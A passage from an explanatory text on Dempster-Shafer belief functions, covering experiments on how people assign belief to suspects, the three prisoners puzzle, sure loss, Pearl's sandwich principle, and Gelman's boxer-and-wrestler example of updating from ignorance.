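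That concession seems to apply to the broken circuit too. Suppose half of factory B's circuits in the equipment are pink. If colour has nothing to do with failure, a broken circuit from factory B is pink half the time, just like one drawn at random. The report therefore favours factory A. Smets's answer is easier to defend when nobody knows how many of factory B's circuits are pink.

### How people assign belief to suspects

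Smets and Kennes thought that argument could not show which model of belief is correct, and that people could only test the models. In *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, Curley (2007) tested part of the theory on 66 graduate students, none of them in law. The students read about the murder of an executive, Thomas Bensten. The police had seven suspects and were sure that one of them had acted alone.

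Each student judged 18 single pieces of evidence, then four pairs and 17 sets of three. One piece, for example, was that the victim had recently fired suspects A, B and E. The students wrote down which sets of suspects the evidence supported and divided a total of 1 among those sets. They could leave some of that total on the set of all seven suspects. They had first practised on an auto theft case, but Curley did not teach them any rule for combining evidence.

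For single pieces of evidence, 95 per cent of the answers put mass only on the set the evidence supported, on the whole frame, or on both. The average mass was highest for a blood type match (0.83) and lowest for a suspect being a baseball fan when a valuable baseball was missing (0.21). The average mass on the whole frame fell from 0.53 for one piece of evidence to 0.32 for two and 0.20 for three, as expected under Dempster's rule.

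Curley concludes that people distinguish the weight of evidence from the likelihood of guilt, but the experiment only partly supports this. The training had explained what it means to put belief on a pair of suspects, and in an earlier study with cruder training only 59 per cent of the answers had the expected form. Curley also did not ask the students for probabilities of guilt, so there is nothing to compare their masses with.

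To see how the students dealt with conflicting evidence, Curley used each student's masses for the single pieces of evidence to calculate what Dempster's rule and Yager's rule would predict for the combinations. Yager's rule moves the conflicting mass to the whole frame. Across 524 answers, the students left an average of 0.27 on the whole frame, compared with predictions of 0.25 from Dempster's rule and 0.44 from Yager's.

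The averages matched closely, but individual answers differed widely. The mass on the whole frame was below the prediction of Dempster's rule in 219 answers and above the prediction of Yager's rule in 127, so two thirds of the answers lay outside the range between the two predictions.

Only 25 of the 66 students responded consistently to conflict. Ten regularly left less on the whole frame than Dempster's rule predicts, and seven left an amount between the two predictions. Curley groups these 17 together because they kept moving belief towards the suspects despite the conflict. The other eight became more hesitant and left an average of 0.56 on the whole frame, compared with the 0.37 predicted by Dempster's rule. Dempster's rule therefore describes the average student well, but not most individual answers.

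For sets of three pieces of evidence without conflict, the students also favoured single suspects more than Dempster's rule does, putting an average of 0.59 on them, compared with 0.32 under the rule. These averages leave out the few cases where both figures were zero. With conflict, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.55 for the students and 0.53 under the rule.

Some of this came from a step that Dempster's rule does not allow. When one piece of evidence pointed to A or D and another pointed to D alone, students sometimes put mass on A alone, as if the second piece had accounted for D's share of the first. They did this in 29 per cent of the cases where it was possible, and 62 of the 66 students did it at least once. Neither piece of evidence pointed to A alone, so in these cases the students were not treating the mass on a pair as Smets's model requires. Curley suggests that people may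 concentrate belief on individuals because they expect to have to decide.

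## The three prisoners: where Dempster's rule and Bayes disagree

In the puzzle of the three prisoners, unlike the murder of Mr Jones, the news comes from a jailer who sometimes has a choice about what to say. Art, Bob and Carl are awaiting execution. The governor has picked one of them at random for a pardon, and the other two will die in the morning. The jailer knows who has the pardon but may not tell Art anything about his own fate. Art argues that at least one of the other two will die, so the jailer would give nothing away by naming one who will. The jailer, who never lies, accepts this and tells Art that Bob will die.

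Art cheers up. His chance of survival was one in three, but now only he and Carl can have the pardon, so he puts it at one in two. He would have reasoned the same way if the jailer had named Carl, so simply asking the question seems to have improved his chances.

Martin Gardner gave a Bayesian solution to the puzzle in 1961. Persi Diaconis brought it into the debate about belief functions in 1978, in a review of Shafer's book, because Dempster's rule seems to lead to the same mistake that Art makes.

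### Four outcomes, three masses

The governor's draw and the jailer's answer together have four possible outcomes. The jailer can choose whom to name only if Art has the pardon. Let α be the probability that the jailer names Bob in that case.

| Who has the pardon | Whom the jailer names | Probability | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Bob | α/3 | 1/3 on this outcome and the next as a pair |
| Art | Carl | (1−α)/3 | (see above) |
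| Bob | Carl | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Carl | Bob | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The draw gives each prisoner a mass of 1/3. If Bob or Carl has the pardon, the jailer can give only one answer. If Art has it, the jailer can name either Bob or Carl, and the story doesn't specify how the jailer chooses, so Art's 1/3 stays on a set of two outcomes, like the 0.5 on Peter and Paul. The belief that the jailer will name Bob is therefore 1/3, from the case where Carl has the pardon, and its plausibility is 2/3.

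Once the jailer has named Bob, a Bayesian calculates Art's chance as:

P(Art has the pardon | jailer names Bob) = (α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α / (1+α)

If the jailer tosses a coin when free to choose, α is 1/2 and Art's chance stays at 1/3. If α is 0, the jailer would have named Carl had Art been spared, so hearing Bob's name means that Art will die. Art's chance rises to 1/2 only if α is 1. As with Big Boss's choice, any opinion about α that treats Bob and Carl alike gives the same answer as the coin toss.

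Dempster conditioning doesn't use α. It moves the whole 1/3 on Art's pair of outcomes to the one in which the jailer names Bob. Carl's 1/3 is unchanged, and the 1/3 on Bob's pardon contradicts the answer, so the conflict is k = 1/3. Dividing the two remaining masses by 2/3 gives Art and Carl 1/2 each.

Envelope conditioning gives Art a belief of 0 / (0 + 1/3) = 0 and a plausibility of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2. These are the minimum and maximum of α/(1+α) as α runs from 0 to 1.

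Suppes and Zanotti proposed a fourth method, the geometric rule, in 1977. It keeps a mass only if the new information allows every outcome in its set. Art's pair includes an outcome in which the jailer names Carl, so the rule discards the pair's mass and leaves Art no chance. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call this the pessimist's answer and Dempster's the optimist's.

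| Method | Art's chance before | If the jailer names Bob | If the jailer names Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 1/3 | α/(1+α) | (1−α)/(2−α) |
| Bayes, with α = 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Dempster conditioning | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Envelope conditioning | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Geometric rule | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Gong and Meng also consider what Art should do if he can swap fates with Carl, the prisoner the jailer did not name. This is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant may switch to another door after the host opens a losing one. They recommend the swap under every rule, because Art's highest possible chance, 1/2, is no better than Carl's lowest.

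Dempster conditioning supports this advice only weakly. It rates the two fates equally, so Art would have no reason to give up anything for the swap. Yet if he always swaps, he is saved whenever Bob or Carl has the pardon, which is two times in three, compared with one time in three if he stays put. These odds hold however the jailer chooses.

### A jailer who names Bob whenever possible

Fagin and Halpern explain where the 1/2 comes from. They imagine a process that first picks one of several non-overlapping sets with known probabilities, then picks a member of that set in some unknown way. Envelope conditioning on B gives the best possible bounds for this process. Dempster conditioning gives the best possible bounds when the second step always picks a member of B if the set contains one.

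For Art, this means assuming that the jailer names Bob whenever that is truthful, so α is 1 and 1/2 is the right answer. Fagin and Halpern call this extra assumption "somewhat unnatural", since nothing in the story supports it.

The assumption makes no difference when B is made up of whole sets from the first step, because each set then lies either inside B or outside it, and the two kinds of conditioning agree. They can give different results when B contains only part of a set, as "the jailer names Bob" contains only one of Art's pair of outcomes.

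The diagnosis also explains why Dempster's interval can never be wider than the envelope interval, because a jailer who favours Bob is one of the jailers that envelope conditioning allows for. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, calls the narrowing a mystery, because Art's belief and plausibility are equal even though nobody has learned anything about α. Someone who saw only the final 1/2 would think it rested on full probabilistic information.

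### Losing money whatever the jailer says

If the jailer names Carl instead, Dempster conditioning again gives Art 1/2, but this figure is right only if the jailer always names Carl when he has a choice. As Gong and Meng point out, no jailer can favour both prisoners in this way. So although 1/2 can be right after either answer, it cannot be right after both for the same jailer.

The result is a sure loss, which Gong and Meng define as an update that moves a probability in the same direction whatever the new information is. Suppose a ticket pays $6 if Art has the pardon. Art considers $2 a fair price before he talks to the jailer and $3 afterwards. A bookmaker can buy the ticket from him for $2, wait for the jailer to name someone, and sell it back for $3. Art then holds the same ticket as before but has lost $1. Under the geometric rule, his price falls instead, so he buys the ticket for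 $2 and then gives it up for nothing.

This trap needs only two prices for one ticket, so it is simpler than the Dutch book against the judge in the murder case, which needed a bet that the bookmaker would refund if Peter was guilty. Art can be trapped in the same way if he uses the betting probabilities in Smets's model, because they are also 1/3 before the answer and 1/2 after it.

Art's mass rises from 1/3 to 1/2 entirely because of rescaling, since it is still 1/3 before the division by 1−k. Rescaling splits the 1/3 that Bob lost equally between Art and Carl, even though the jailer was certain to name Bob if Carl had the pardon and might not have if Art had it.

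Gong and Meng prove that envelope conditioning can never cause a sure loss. For any single value of α, Art's chances after the two possible answers, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to 1/3. With α = 1/4, for example, the jailer names Bob with probability 0.42, which leaves Art a chance of 0.20, and names Carl with probability 0.58, which leaves him a chance of 0.43. However, envelope conditioning widens Art's chance from exactly 1/3 to a range from 0 to 1/2 whichever name he hears, an effect known as dilation.

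The two ranges also don't show that Art's chances after the two answers are linked. A higher α raises one and lowers the other, so either could be close to 1/2, but not both. Treating the ranges as independent allows pairs of chances that no value of α can produce.

### Pearl's sandwich

Pearl's main criticism is that Dempster conditioning breaks a rule of reasoning that does not depend on probability theory. If someone would hold one degree of belief in A on learning B, and another on learning that B is false, their present belief should lie somewhere between the two. Pearl calls this the sandwich principle and writes the part that matters here as:

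Bel(A) ≥ the smaller of Bel(A given B) and Bel(A given ¬B)

For Art, the left side is 1/3 and the right side is 1/2.

The principle matters for decisions. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle holds that a person who would choose the same action whatever the result of an experiment should choose it without running the experiment. Suppose Art has an escape plan with a 40 per cent chance of success. Escaping looks better than waiting before he questions the jailer, but waiting looks better afterwards, whichever name he hears. If he trusts this reasoning, he should change his plan without asking, and he might pay for a conversation from which he can learn nothing. Pearl warns that such an agent will spend resources on useless information, or on just imagining it.

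Fagin and Halpern prove that envelope conditioning satisfies the inequality as follows. Suppose the new belief in A would be at least 0.3 whether we learned that B is true or that B is false. Then every compatible probability function gives A a conditional probability of at least 0.3 in both cases. The unconditional probability of A is a weighted average of the two, so it is also at least 0.3. Since this holds for every compatible function, the belief in A must already be at least 0.3.

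Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* reports an objection by Nic Wilson, who noticed that sets of probabilities also violate the sandwich principle. Wilson is right about the principle as Pearl words it. Under envelope conditioning, Art's belief falls from 1/3 to 0 after either answer, so his initial belief does not lie between the two later ones. But Pearl's inequality still holds, and only violating the inequality leads to a sure loss.

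A breach can occur without rescaling. In another of Pearl's examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will guess which by tossing a coin, with heads for ham and tails for turkey, and Paul wins $1,000 if the guess is right. Nobody knows anything about Mary's habits. Neither side of the coin guarantees a win, so Paul's belief in winning is 0. If he learns that the sandwich is ham, his belief rises to 1/2, because heads would now guarantee a win. It also rises to 1/2 if he learns that the sandwich is turkey. No rescaling is needed in either case, because none of the masses conflict.

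Pearl attributes this to the meaning of belief, which he reads as a probability of provability. Paul can prove more from his evidence once he knows what is in the sandwich, and a claim can easily become more provable whichever fact is learned. This becomes a problem when someone uses provability as a guide to action.

In Smets's model, Paul would bet according to his pignistic probability of winning, which is 1/2 both before and after he learns what Mary made. This answers the objection from the sandwich example. The same reply fails for Art, whose pignistic probability does change, so the prisoners example is the stronger objection to the model.

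### The price of envelope conditioning

Envelope conditioning protects Art from the bookmaker, but it has its own problems. A set of probability functions can contain more information than a belief function, which records only the lowest and highest probability of each set.

Fagin and Halpern show this with three points, which can stand for three suspects, Ann, Bill and Cora. Suppose an investigator knows that Ann and Bill are equally likely to be guilty, each with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. The belief function with these bounds puts 1/4 on each of Ann, Bill, {Ann, Cora} and {Bill, Cora}. It keeps the bounds but loses the equality, because it also allows probabilities of 1/2 for Ann and 1/4 for Bill.

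The equality matters if Cora turns out to be innocent. The original information then makes Ann's probability exactly 1/2, whereas envelope conditioning on the belief function gives only a range, from (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3 to 2/3.

The same loss can occur between updates, so the result can depend on the order in which we learn the facts. In an example with a fourth suspect, Dan, the evidence puts 1/4 on each of Ann, Bill, Dan and {Cora, Dan}. Cora and Dan both have alibis.

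| How the investigator learns of the alibis | Ann's probability |
|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.50 |
| Dan's first, then Cora's | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Cora's first, then Dan's | 0.43 to 0.57 |

Every compatible probability function gives Ann and Bill 1/4 each, so clearing the other two at once leaves each with exactly 1/2. If the investigator clears Dan first, Ann's and Bill's probabilities each lie between 1/3 and 1/2. They are still equal, but the updated belief function doesn't include that constraint, so the second update uses only the bounds. Dempster conditioning gives each of them 1/2 regardless of the order.

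Shafer doubts that order should be irrelevant. When a fixed procedure determines what someone can learn, each new fact adds detail to the last, so nobody could learn the facts in reverse. This is a fair reply to a complaint about swapping two facts, but updating twice can change the result even when the order is fixed. An investigator who can only hear of Dan's alibi first still ends up with 0.40 to 0.60 instead of 0.50 because they updated twice. The practical remedy is to keep the original belief function and condition it once on everything learned so far.

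Pearl adds that envelope conditioning has no natural version for uncertain evidence. If a report is equally likely to mean A or not A, the obvious extension averages the two updates and always gives A a belief of 1/2, even if the belief was 0.9 before. Dempster's rule leaves a prior probability of 0.9 unchanged, which seems right for a report that favours neither side.

Many sets of probabilities also have bounds that no belief function can match. In one of Pearl's examples, exactly one of three events will happen, and each has a probability of at most 1/2. If the upper bound on each event is 1/2, the belief in the other two together must be 1/2. No single event has any belief, so each of the three pairs would need a mass of 1/2. The masses would then add up to 1.5, but they must add up to 1.

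### When a report can be taken at face value

Art's mistake was to leave out how the jailer decides what to say. He considered only who had the pardon, started with 1/3 for each prisoner, and removed Bob. These masses form an ordinary probability function, with no nonspecific mass, so Bayes' rule and Dempster conditioning agree on 1/2. That answer is wrong for a jailer who tosses a coin.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, study when this omission is harmless. Suppose someone hears that the truth lies in a set U. They can safely condition on U if the report was equally likely under every possibility in U:

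P(report U | w) is the same for every w in U that has positive probability

Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random and use it in work on missing data. It applies when we observe only a set containing the true value, and it requires that the probability of observing that set be the same whichever of its members is true.

No jailer can meet the condition for both reports. Naming Bob amounts to reporting {Art, Carl}, which has probability 1 if Carl has the pardon and α if Art has it, so α must be 1. Naming Carl amounts to reporting {Art, Bob}, which has probability 1 if Bob has the pardon and 1−α if Art has it, so α must be 0. Grünwald and Halpern prove more generally that when there are two possible reports and both sometimes occur, the condition fails unless the overlap between the two sets has probability 0 or 1. In the puzzle the overlap is Art, who has the pardon with probability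 1/3.

Other procedures do satisfy the condition, and the same news can then justify a different conclusion.

| Procedure | Art's chance if he hears that Bob will die | After other answers | Condition met for every answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art asks whether Bob will die, and the jailer replies | 1/2 | 0 if Bob will live | Yes |
| The jailer tosses a coin to name one of the two who will die, even if it is Art | 1/2 | 1/2 for Carl, 0 for Art | Yes |
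| The jailer names Bob or Carl, and tosses a coin if free to choose | 1/3 | 1/3 for Carl | No |
| The jailer names Bob whenever possible | 1/2 | 0 for Carl | No |
| The jailer names Carl whenever possible | 0 | 1/2 for Carl | No |

If Art asks about Bob in particular, the possible replies don't overlap, and Grünwald and Halpern show that this is the only arrangement of reports that guarantees the condition. The coin toss between the two condemned men also meets the condition, because every prisoner who might have the pardon is compatible with two of the three possible reports, and the jailer makes each of those two with probability 1/2. In both procedures Art risks hearing bad news about himself, which balances the good news when he hears that Bob is condemned, but the jailer in the puzzle removes that risk.

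A Bayesian can always avoid the problem by working with the four outcomes, where "the jailer names Bob" and "the jailer names Carl" do not overlap. This can be difficult outside puzzles. For example, a lost soldier who radios headquarters for help can hardly list everything headquarters might say, and Grünwald and Halpern note that the need for the larger model may become clear only after the message arrives.

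Enlarging the frame to four outcomes does not correct Dempster conditioning, which still gives 1/2. Art can therefore go wrong either by leaving the jailer out of the model or by including the jailer and then transferring the whole mass of his pair to the outcome that fits the answer. In the murder case, only the transfer was in dispute. Peter's alibi meets the condition, because he was certain to have one if either of the others was guilty, but Dempster conditioning and Bayes still gave different answers.

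### Bounds on a probability or a record of evidence

Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, trace many of the theory's paradoxes to confusing two readings of a belief function. It can be a generalized probability, whose values bound how likely things are, or a representation of evidence, which turns one probability function into another.

Someone who reads the numbers as bounds can update them on a new fact with envelope conditioning, the rule that keeps them correct as bounds. Dempster's rule has no justification on this reading. The masses on Art's four outcomes describe a random draw with one unknown probability, so they give bounds, and envelope conditioning gives the interval from 0 to 1/2.

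The evidence reading permits Dempster's rule, but it requires Art to keep two things apart. The governor's draw is his prior, and the jailer's answer is the evidence. In the jaundice case, combining a mass function with a full prior multiplied each disease's prior by its plausibility, so Art needs masses whose plausibilities match the likelihoods of the answer. These are α for Art, 0 for Bob and 1 for Carl, which gives:

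m({Art, Carl}) = α, m({Carl}) = 1−α

Combining this with the prior of 1/3 each leaves α/3 for Art and 1/3 for Carl. Rescaling gives Art α/(1+α), as in the Bayesian analysis. If the jailer tosses a coin, half the mass of the evidence is on Carl alone, and Art's chance stays at 1/3.

So Dempster's rule gives the right answer when the mass function describes the evidence correctly, and putting all the mass on {Art, Carl} describes the evidence correctly only if α is 1. But the rule cannot supply a value for α. If Art has no opinion about the jailer's habits, he can try every value and report the range, though he is then calculating bounds again.

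Pearl similarly thinks belief functions are best used to describe evidence before it is combined with a prior. When people say they are 20 per cent sure that something is true, they expect the listener to believe it more than before, even though 0.2 would be a low probability. A mass of 0.2 on the claim has that effect, since it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.25 in its favour. But Pearl also questions whether masses are needed for this, since likelihoods would do the same with simpler arithmetic. Two quite different mass functions can give every single hypothesis the same plausibility, and combining either one with a full prior then gives the same result.

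### Shafer's replies

Shafer rejects the reading of belief functions as bounds on probabilities, and says he chose the name "belief function" to avoid it. In his standard example, a witness called Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90 per cent of the time, mostly on other subjects, so he has a belief of 0.9 that the tree has fallen. The 90 per cent is not a lower bound on how often trees fall on his car, and Shafer sees no reason to suppose that such a frequency exists. Like Denœux, he therefore attaches no meaning to the compatible probability functions.

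This defence works for testimony, but the prisoners' case is different, as Shafer agrees. The 1/3 for each prisoner is a chance of survival, because a random draw settles who lives. Shafer concludes that Dempster's rule does not apply to the puzzle, because the rule requires independent items of evidence with no systematic bias in how they interact. The jailer introduces such a bias by always reporting a set that contains Art. Dempster's rule is therefore wrong here for the same reason that simple Bayesian conditioning is wrong on the small frame. Shafer also does not accept Dempster conditioning on the four outcomes when the pardon comes from a random draw.

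Shafer therefore gives up the 1/2 that his critics attack. Smets's defence of the transfer in the murder case would keep it. Shafer's position is safer, but users must judge for themselves whether there is "no systematic bias", because the phrase has no precise definition outside a full probability model. He admits this and says he would like to be able to make the condition more exact.

Shafer's answer to the sandwich principle is less successful. He argues that the principle has force only when someone knows in advance that they will learn either B or its opposite. Most everyday evidence is not like that, because a witness could have mentioned any number of things. But the jailer has to name Bob or Carl, so Art's case meets Shafer's own requirement. Shafer grants that in such a case, if a belief is bound to rise, it seems odd that it hasn't risen already. He escapes the objection because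 he holds that Dempster's rule doesn't apply here, not because the principle is weak.

Shafer also suggests that Dempster's rule might be appropriate if the three equal beliefs came from evidence like Betty's instead of a draw. Suppose Art does not know how the governor decided but has received a coded note naming the lucky prisoner. The sender picked one of three codes at random, and the note means Art, Bob or Carl depending on the code. Art's beliefs are again 1/3 each, and Dempster's rule again gives 1/2 once the jailer names Bob. A Bayesian would still object, because changing the source of the 1/3 does not change the jailer's bias.

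These exchanges rest on a disagreement about what a degree of belief is for. Pearl asks why someone repairing a circuit, who wants to know the probability that a component is faulty, should care about the probability that the evidence proves it faulty. He sees better uses for provability, such as estimating the chance that shortages will force a builder to change a design. Shafer replies that Pearl takes the probability of a fault for granted, and that sometimes nobody can construct a convincing one. That is a good reason to use belief functions for Betty and the tree, but it has less force for Art, who knows the odds of the draw and lacks only an opinion about how the jailer chooses between two names.

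## The boxer, the wrestler and the coin: updating from complete ignorance

The three prisoners knew that the governor had drawn a name at random, but sometimes we have no random draw to start from. In his 1976 book, Shafer asks whether there is life around the star Sirius, assuming that we have no evidence either way. If we split probability equally over the frame {life, no life}, life gets 1/2. We could also divide "no life" into "planets without life" and "no planets", as Cuzzolin does when he retells the example in *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018). An equal split over the three possibilities gives life 1/3, although we have learned nothing about Sirius.

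Under the vacuous mass function, "life" and "no life" each have belief 0 and plausibility 1 on either list, however finely we divide "no life". Pignistic probabilities do depend on how we divide the possibilities, as in Smets and Kennes's example of John's visit.

A defender of equal splits can say that they apply only to interchangeable alternatives, like the faces of a die. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) discusses a book of unknown colour. If the book has a probability of 1/2 of being red because it is either red or not red, the same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue, for a total of 1.5. The mistake is to treat "red" and "not red" as interchangeable. Restricting the principle avoids this contradiction, but "life" and "no life" aren't interchangeable either, so a Bayesian still needs to get a prior for Sirius from somewhere else.

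Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that no probability distribution represents complete ignorance. Someone who knows nothing should have the same degree of belief in every claim that could be true or false, and in each part of it. "Planets without life" is part of "no life", so the two should get the same value. If these values were probabilities, "no planets" would have a probability of zero, and similar reasoning would rule out every other hypothesis too. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) finds that no single probability function meets its definition of ignorance, but that the vacuous mass function and the set of all probability functions both do. These two are equivalent until someone learns something.

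### A fight and a fair coin

The statistician Andrew Gelman published a test case in 2006. The world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler, and we have no idea who will win. Somebody also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events then tells us that the boxer won if and only if the coin landed heads.

The frame has four outcomes. The coin supplies the only masses, and each covers both possible winners:

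| Coin | Mass | Outcomes it covers | Outcome left after the testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | Boxer wins, wrestler wins | Boxer wins |
| Tails | 0.5 | Boxer wins, wrestler wins | Wrestler wins |

Dempster conditioning moves each 0.5 to the outcome that fits the testimony. There is no conflict, so the boxer's belief and plausibility, which were 0 and 1, both become 1/2. They would also have become 1/2 if the witness had said that the boxer won if and only if the coin fell tails. Gong and Meng call this contraction, because the interval narrows whichever of the two reports the witness gives. Anyone with no idea about a question could toss a coin, ask an expert whether it matches the answer, and end up with a precise 1/2.

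Some compatible probability functions give zero probability to the coin and the fight matching, so they can't be conditioned on the match. Gong and Meng leave these out of envelope conditioning. The boxer's chance then still ranges from 0 to 1. The coin's chance of having fallen heads, which was exactly 1/2, now has the same range, because "heads" and "the boxer won" have become the same event. Learning that the coin and the fight did not match would widen the range just as much. This is dilation, which also occurred when Art questioned the jailer.

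For a Bayesian, let π be the boxer's prior chance of winning, and suppose the fight and the coin are independent. Then:

P(boxer won | match) = 0.5π / [0.5π + 0.5(1−π)] = π

The testimony leaves the boxer's chance of winning at π but changes the coin's chance of heads from 1/2 to π. If π = 0.9, for example, the boxer probably won, and since the coin matched the result, it probably landed heads. If π = 1/2, neither probability changes.

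| Method | Assumption about the coin and the fight | Boxer won | Coin fell heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster conditioning | The testimony does not affect the coin's 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Envelope conditioning | None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Bayes, every π from 0 to 1 | Independent | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Bayes, π = 1/2 | Independent | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bayes, π = 0.9 | Independent | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Gelman concluded that sets of priors let ignorance spread too far, and that belief functions reduce to a simple Bayesian model. The second criticism is largely right. Even with a biased coin, Dempster conditioning gives the same answer as a Bayesian with an even prior. But Dempster's answer doesn't depend on how we list the results of the fight. A Bayesian who lists a knockout and a points win for the boxer separately, and splits the prior equally among the three results, gets 2/3 for both the boxer and the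 coin.

In *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again*, Gelman (2011) published an objection from a reader, Mike Grosskopf. Grosskopf accepted that the two probabilities must be equal after the testimony, but did not see why the probability of heads should have to become the boxer's unknown π. The formula shows that it must if the coin and the fight are independent. If they are not, let a be the boxer's chance of winning given heads, and c the wrestler's chance given tails. The probability of heads after the testimony is then a/(a+c), which stays at 1/2 only if a and c are equal.

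They are equal if the coin decides the fight, because both are then 1. Gong and Meng point out that the witness could mean this. The witness may have just happened to see that the coin and the fight matched, or may somehow know that heads makes the boxer win and tails makes the wrestler win. In the second case, the boxer has a chance of 1/2, and Dempster's answer is correct.

The second reading also removes the contraction. If the coin decides the fight in the boxer's favour on heads, "the boxer won if and only if it fell tails" was never possible, so the two reports aren't alternative answers to one question. This kind of learning is called revision, as opposed to focusing, which is learning how a particular case turned out. Gong and Meng follow Shafer in asking for a protocol, a statement of what we could have learned. Gelman's story has no protocol, but most people would take the witness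 to be describing a coincidence, in which case nothing justifies the boxer's 1/2.

### Why a vacuous start is hard to leave

Suppose our beliefs about a claim A are vacuous, meaning that A has belief 0 and plausibility 1, and we then learn E, which had positive belief. Gong and Meng prove that A still has belief 0 and plausibility 1 whether we update by envelope conditioning or by the geometric rule.

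A starts with belief 0, and belief in "A and E" can't exceed belief in A, so it is also 0. A starts with plausibility 1, which means that belief in "not A" is 0, and so is belief in "not A, and E". The geometric rule divides these zeros by the belief in E, so A and "not A" both still have belief 0, and the interval for A still runs from 0 to 1. The envelope interval is never narrower than the geometric one, so it also runs from 0 to 1.

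The result is less surprising in terms of probability functions. Complete ignorance about A allows both a function that gives A probability 0 and one that gives it probability 1. Conditioning either function on evidence with positive probability under it leaves the probability of A unchanged, so the bounds stay at 0 and 1 however strong the evidence is.

Dempster conditioning divides plausibilities instead. In the fight example, the event that the boxer won and the coin matched the result has plausibility 1/2, and the event that the coin matched has plausibility 1, so the plausibility that the boxer won falls from 1 to 1/2. The theorem doesn't cover this example because the event that the coin matched had belief 0, so the geometric rule would have to divide 0 by 0.

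Gong and Meng regard avoiding sure loss and learning from complete ignorance as basic requirements, but none of the three rules meets both. Envelope conditioning doesn't allow learning, the geometric rule meets neither requirement, and Dempster's rule allows learning but exposed Art to a sure loss.

### Estimating a chance without a prior

The theorem matters for statistics, where people often want to learn from data without choosing a prior. Suppose the boxer and the wrestler fight ten times and the boxer wins seven. Let θ be the boxer's constant chance of winning each fight. How strongly do the results support the claim that the boxer is the better fighter, meaning that θ is above 1/2?

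Cuzzolin reviews several approaches, including Larry Wasserman's, which updates a whole set of priors by Bayes' rule. If the set contains every prior, the probability that θ is above 1/2 ranges from 0 to 1 both before and after the fights. The lower bound stays at 0 because a prior that puts all its probability on θ = 0.4 does not change after seven wins in ten, or 700 in 1,000. In the formula for the upper bound printed in Cuzzolin's survey, the last term should be a lower integral instead of an upper one. The formula would give 0.69 here as printed, but it gives 1 with that correction.

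We can learn from evidence with a single uniform prior, but which prior is uniform depends on what we choose to measure. If we spread probability evenly over θ, the boxer's chance of winning a fight, the boxer has a 0.5 probability of being the better fighter. If we spread it evenly over θ², the chance of winning two fights in a row, that probability is 0.75.

Dempster's own method avoids the choice. It gives each fight a hidden number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the boxer wins if the number is no greater than θ. After seven wins in ten fights, θ must lie between the seventh and eighth smallest of the ten hidden numbers. The distribution of those numbers gives a probability for each interval, and these intervals act as focal sets. The belief that θ is above 1/2 is 0.83, the probability that the whole interval lies above 1/2. The plausibility is 0.95, the probability that at least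 part of the interval does.

Another approach starts from the likelihood, the probability of the data for each value of θ. The belief function must depend only on the likelihood, give the Bayesian answer when combined with a prior, and otherwise commit to as little as possible. Only one belief function meets these requirements, and it gives each θ a plausibility equal to its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood, here the one at θ = 0.7.

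| Method | θ above 1/2, before the fights | After seven wins in ten |
|---|---|---|
| All priors, updated by Bayes' rule | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Bayes, uniform over θ | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Bayes, uniform over θ² | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Dempster's hidden numbers | 0 to 1 | 0.83 to 0.95 |
| Likelihood-based belief function | 0 to 1 | 0.56 to 1 |

Dempster's lower figure, 0.83, is also 1 minus the probability (0.17) that the boxer would win seven or more fights out of ten if the fighters were evenly matched. The method is therefore unlikely to give strong support to a boxer who is not the better fighter.

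Dempster's method requires us to assume that the hidden numbers are still uniformly distributed after we have seen the results. Cuzzolin describes this as continuing to believe in their original distribution. Dempster conditioning likewise kept the probability of heads at 1/2 for Gelman's coin after the testimony. Cuzzolin also objects that nobody can observe the hidden numbers and that the same statistical model allows other ways of defining them. Shafer argued in 1982 that we can reach a similar result by starting from complete ignorance about the long-run frequency of wins. For two possible outcomes, only one belief function meets his conditions, and it agrees with Dempster's. Shafer gave no proofs, however, and the construction is less direct when there are more outcomes.

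The likelihood-based method needs no hidden numbers, but Cuzzolin points out that it can produce only nested focal sets. The answer can also depend on whether we pool the data before or after turning them into belief functions.

Updating a set of priors can narrow the range of probabilities if the set excludes priors that respond too little to data. In 1996 the statistician Peter Walley proposed a set that allows any probability between 0 and 1 for the next fight but excludes priors that are certain about θ. With Walley's usual settings, seven wins in ten give the boxer a probability between 7/12 and 9/12 of winning the next fight. This is consistent with Gong and Meng's theorem, which concerns every probability function compatible with the bounds. But someone has to decide how little a prior may respond to data before it is excluded.

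### Balance, weight and specificity

Philosophers disagree about whether ignorance calls for a range of probabilities. In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), James M. Joyce distinguishes the balance, weight and specificity of evidence. Balance is how strongly the evidence favours one side, and weight is how much evidence there is. Five wins in ten fights and 500 in 1,000 have the same balance, but the second record has more weight. Specificity is how well the evidence separates a claim from its alternatives. The witness who saw one of the brothers leave the house gave strong evidence with little specificity.

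Joyce thinks unspecific evidence calls for an imprecise credence, a degree of belief represented by a set of probability functions. In a 2010 paper, he imagines drawing a coin from an urn. The coin is black on one side and grey on the other, and its chance of landing black could be anything between 0 and 1. Nobody knows how common each bias is. With a uniform prior over the biases, the probability of fewer than 17 blacks in 100 tosses is 17/101, very slightly higher than the 1/6 probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that we have evidence for anything so exact.

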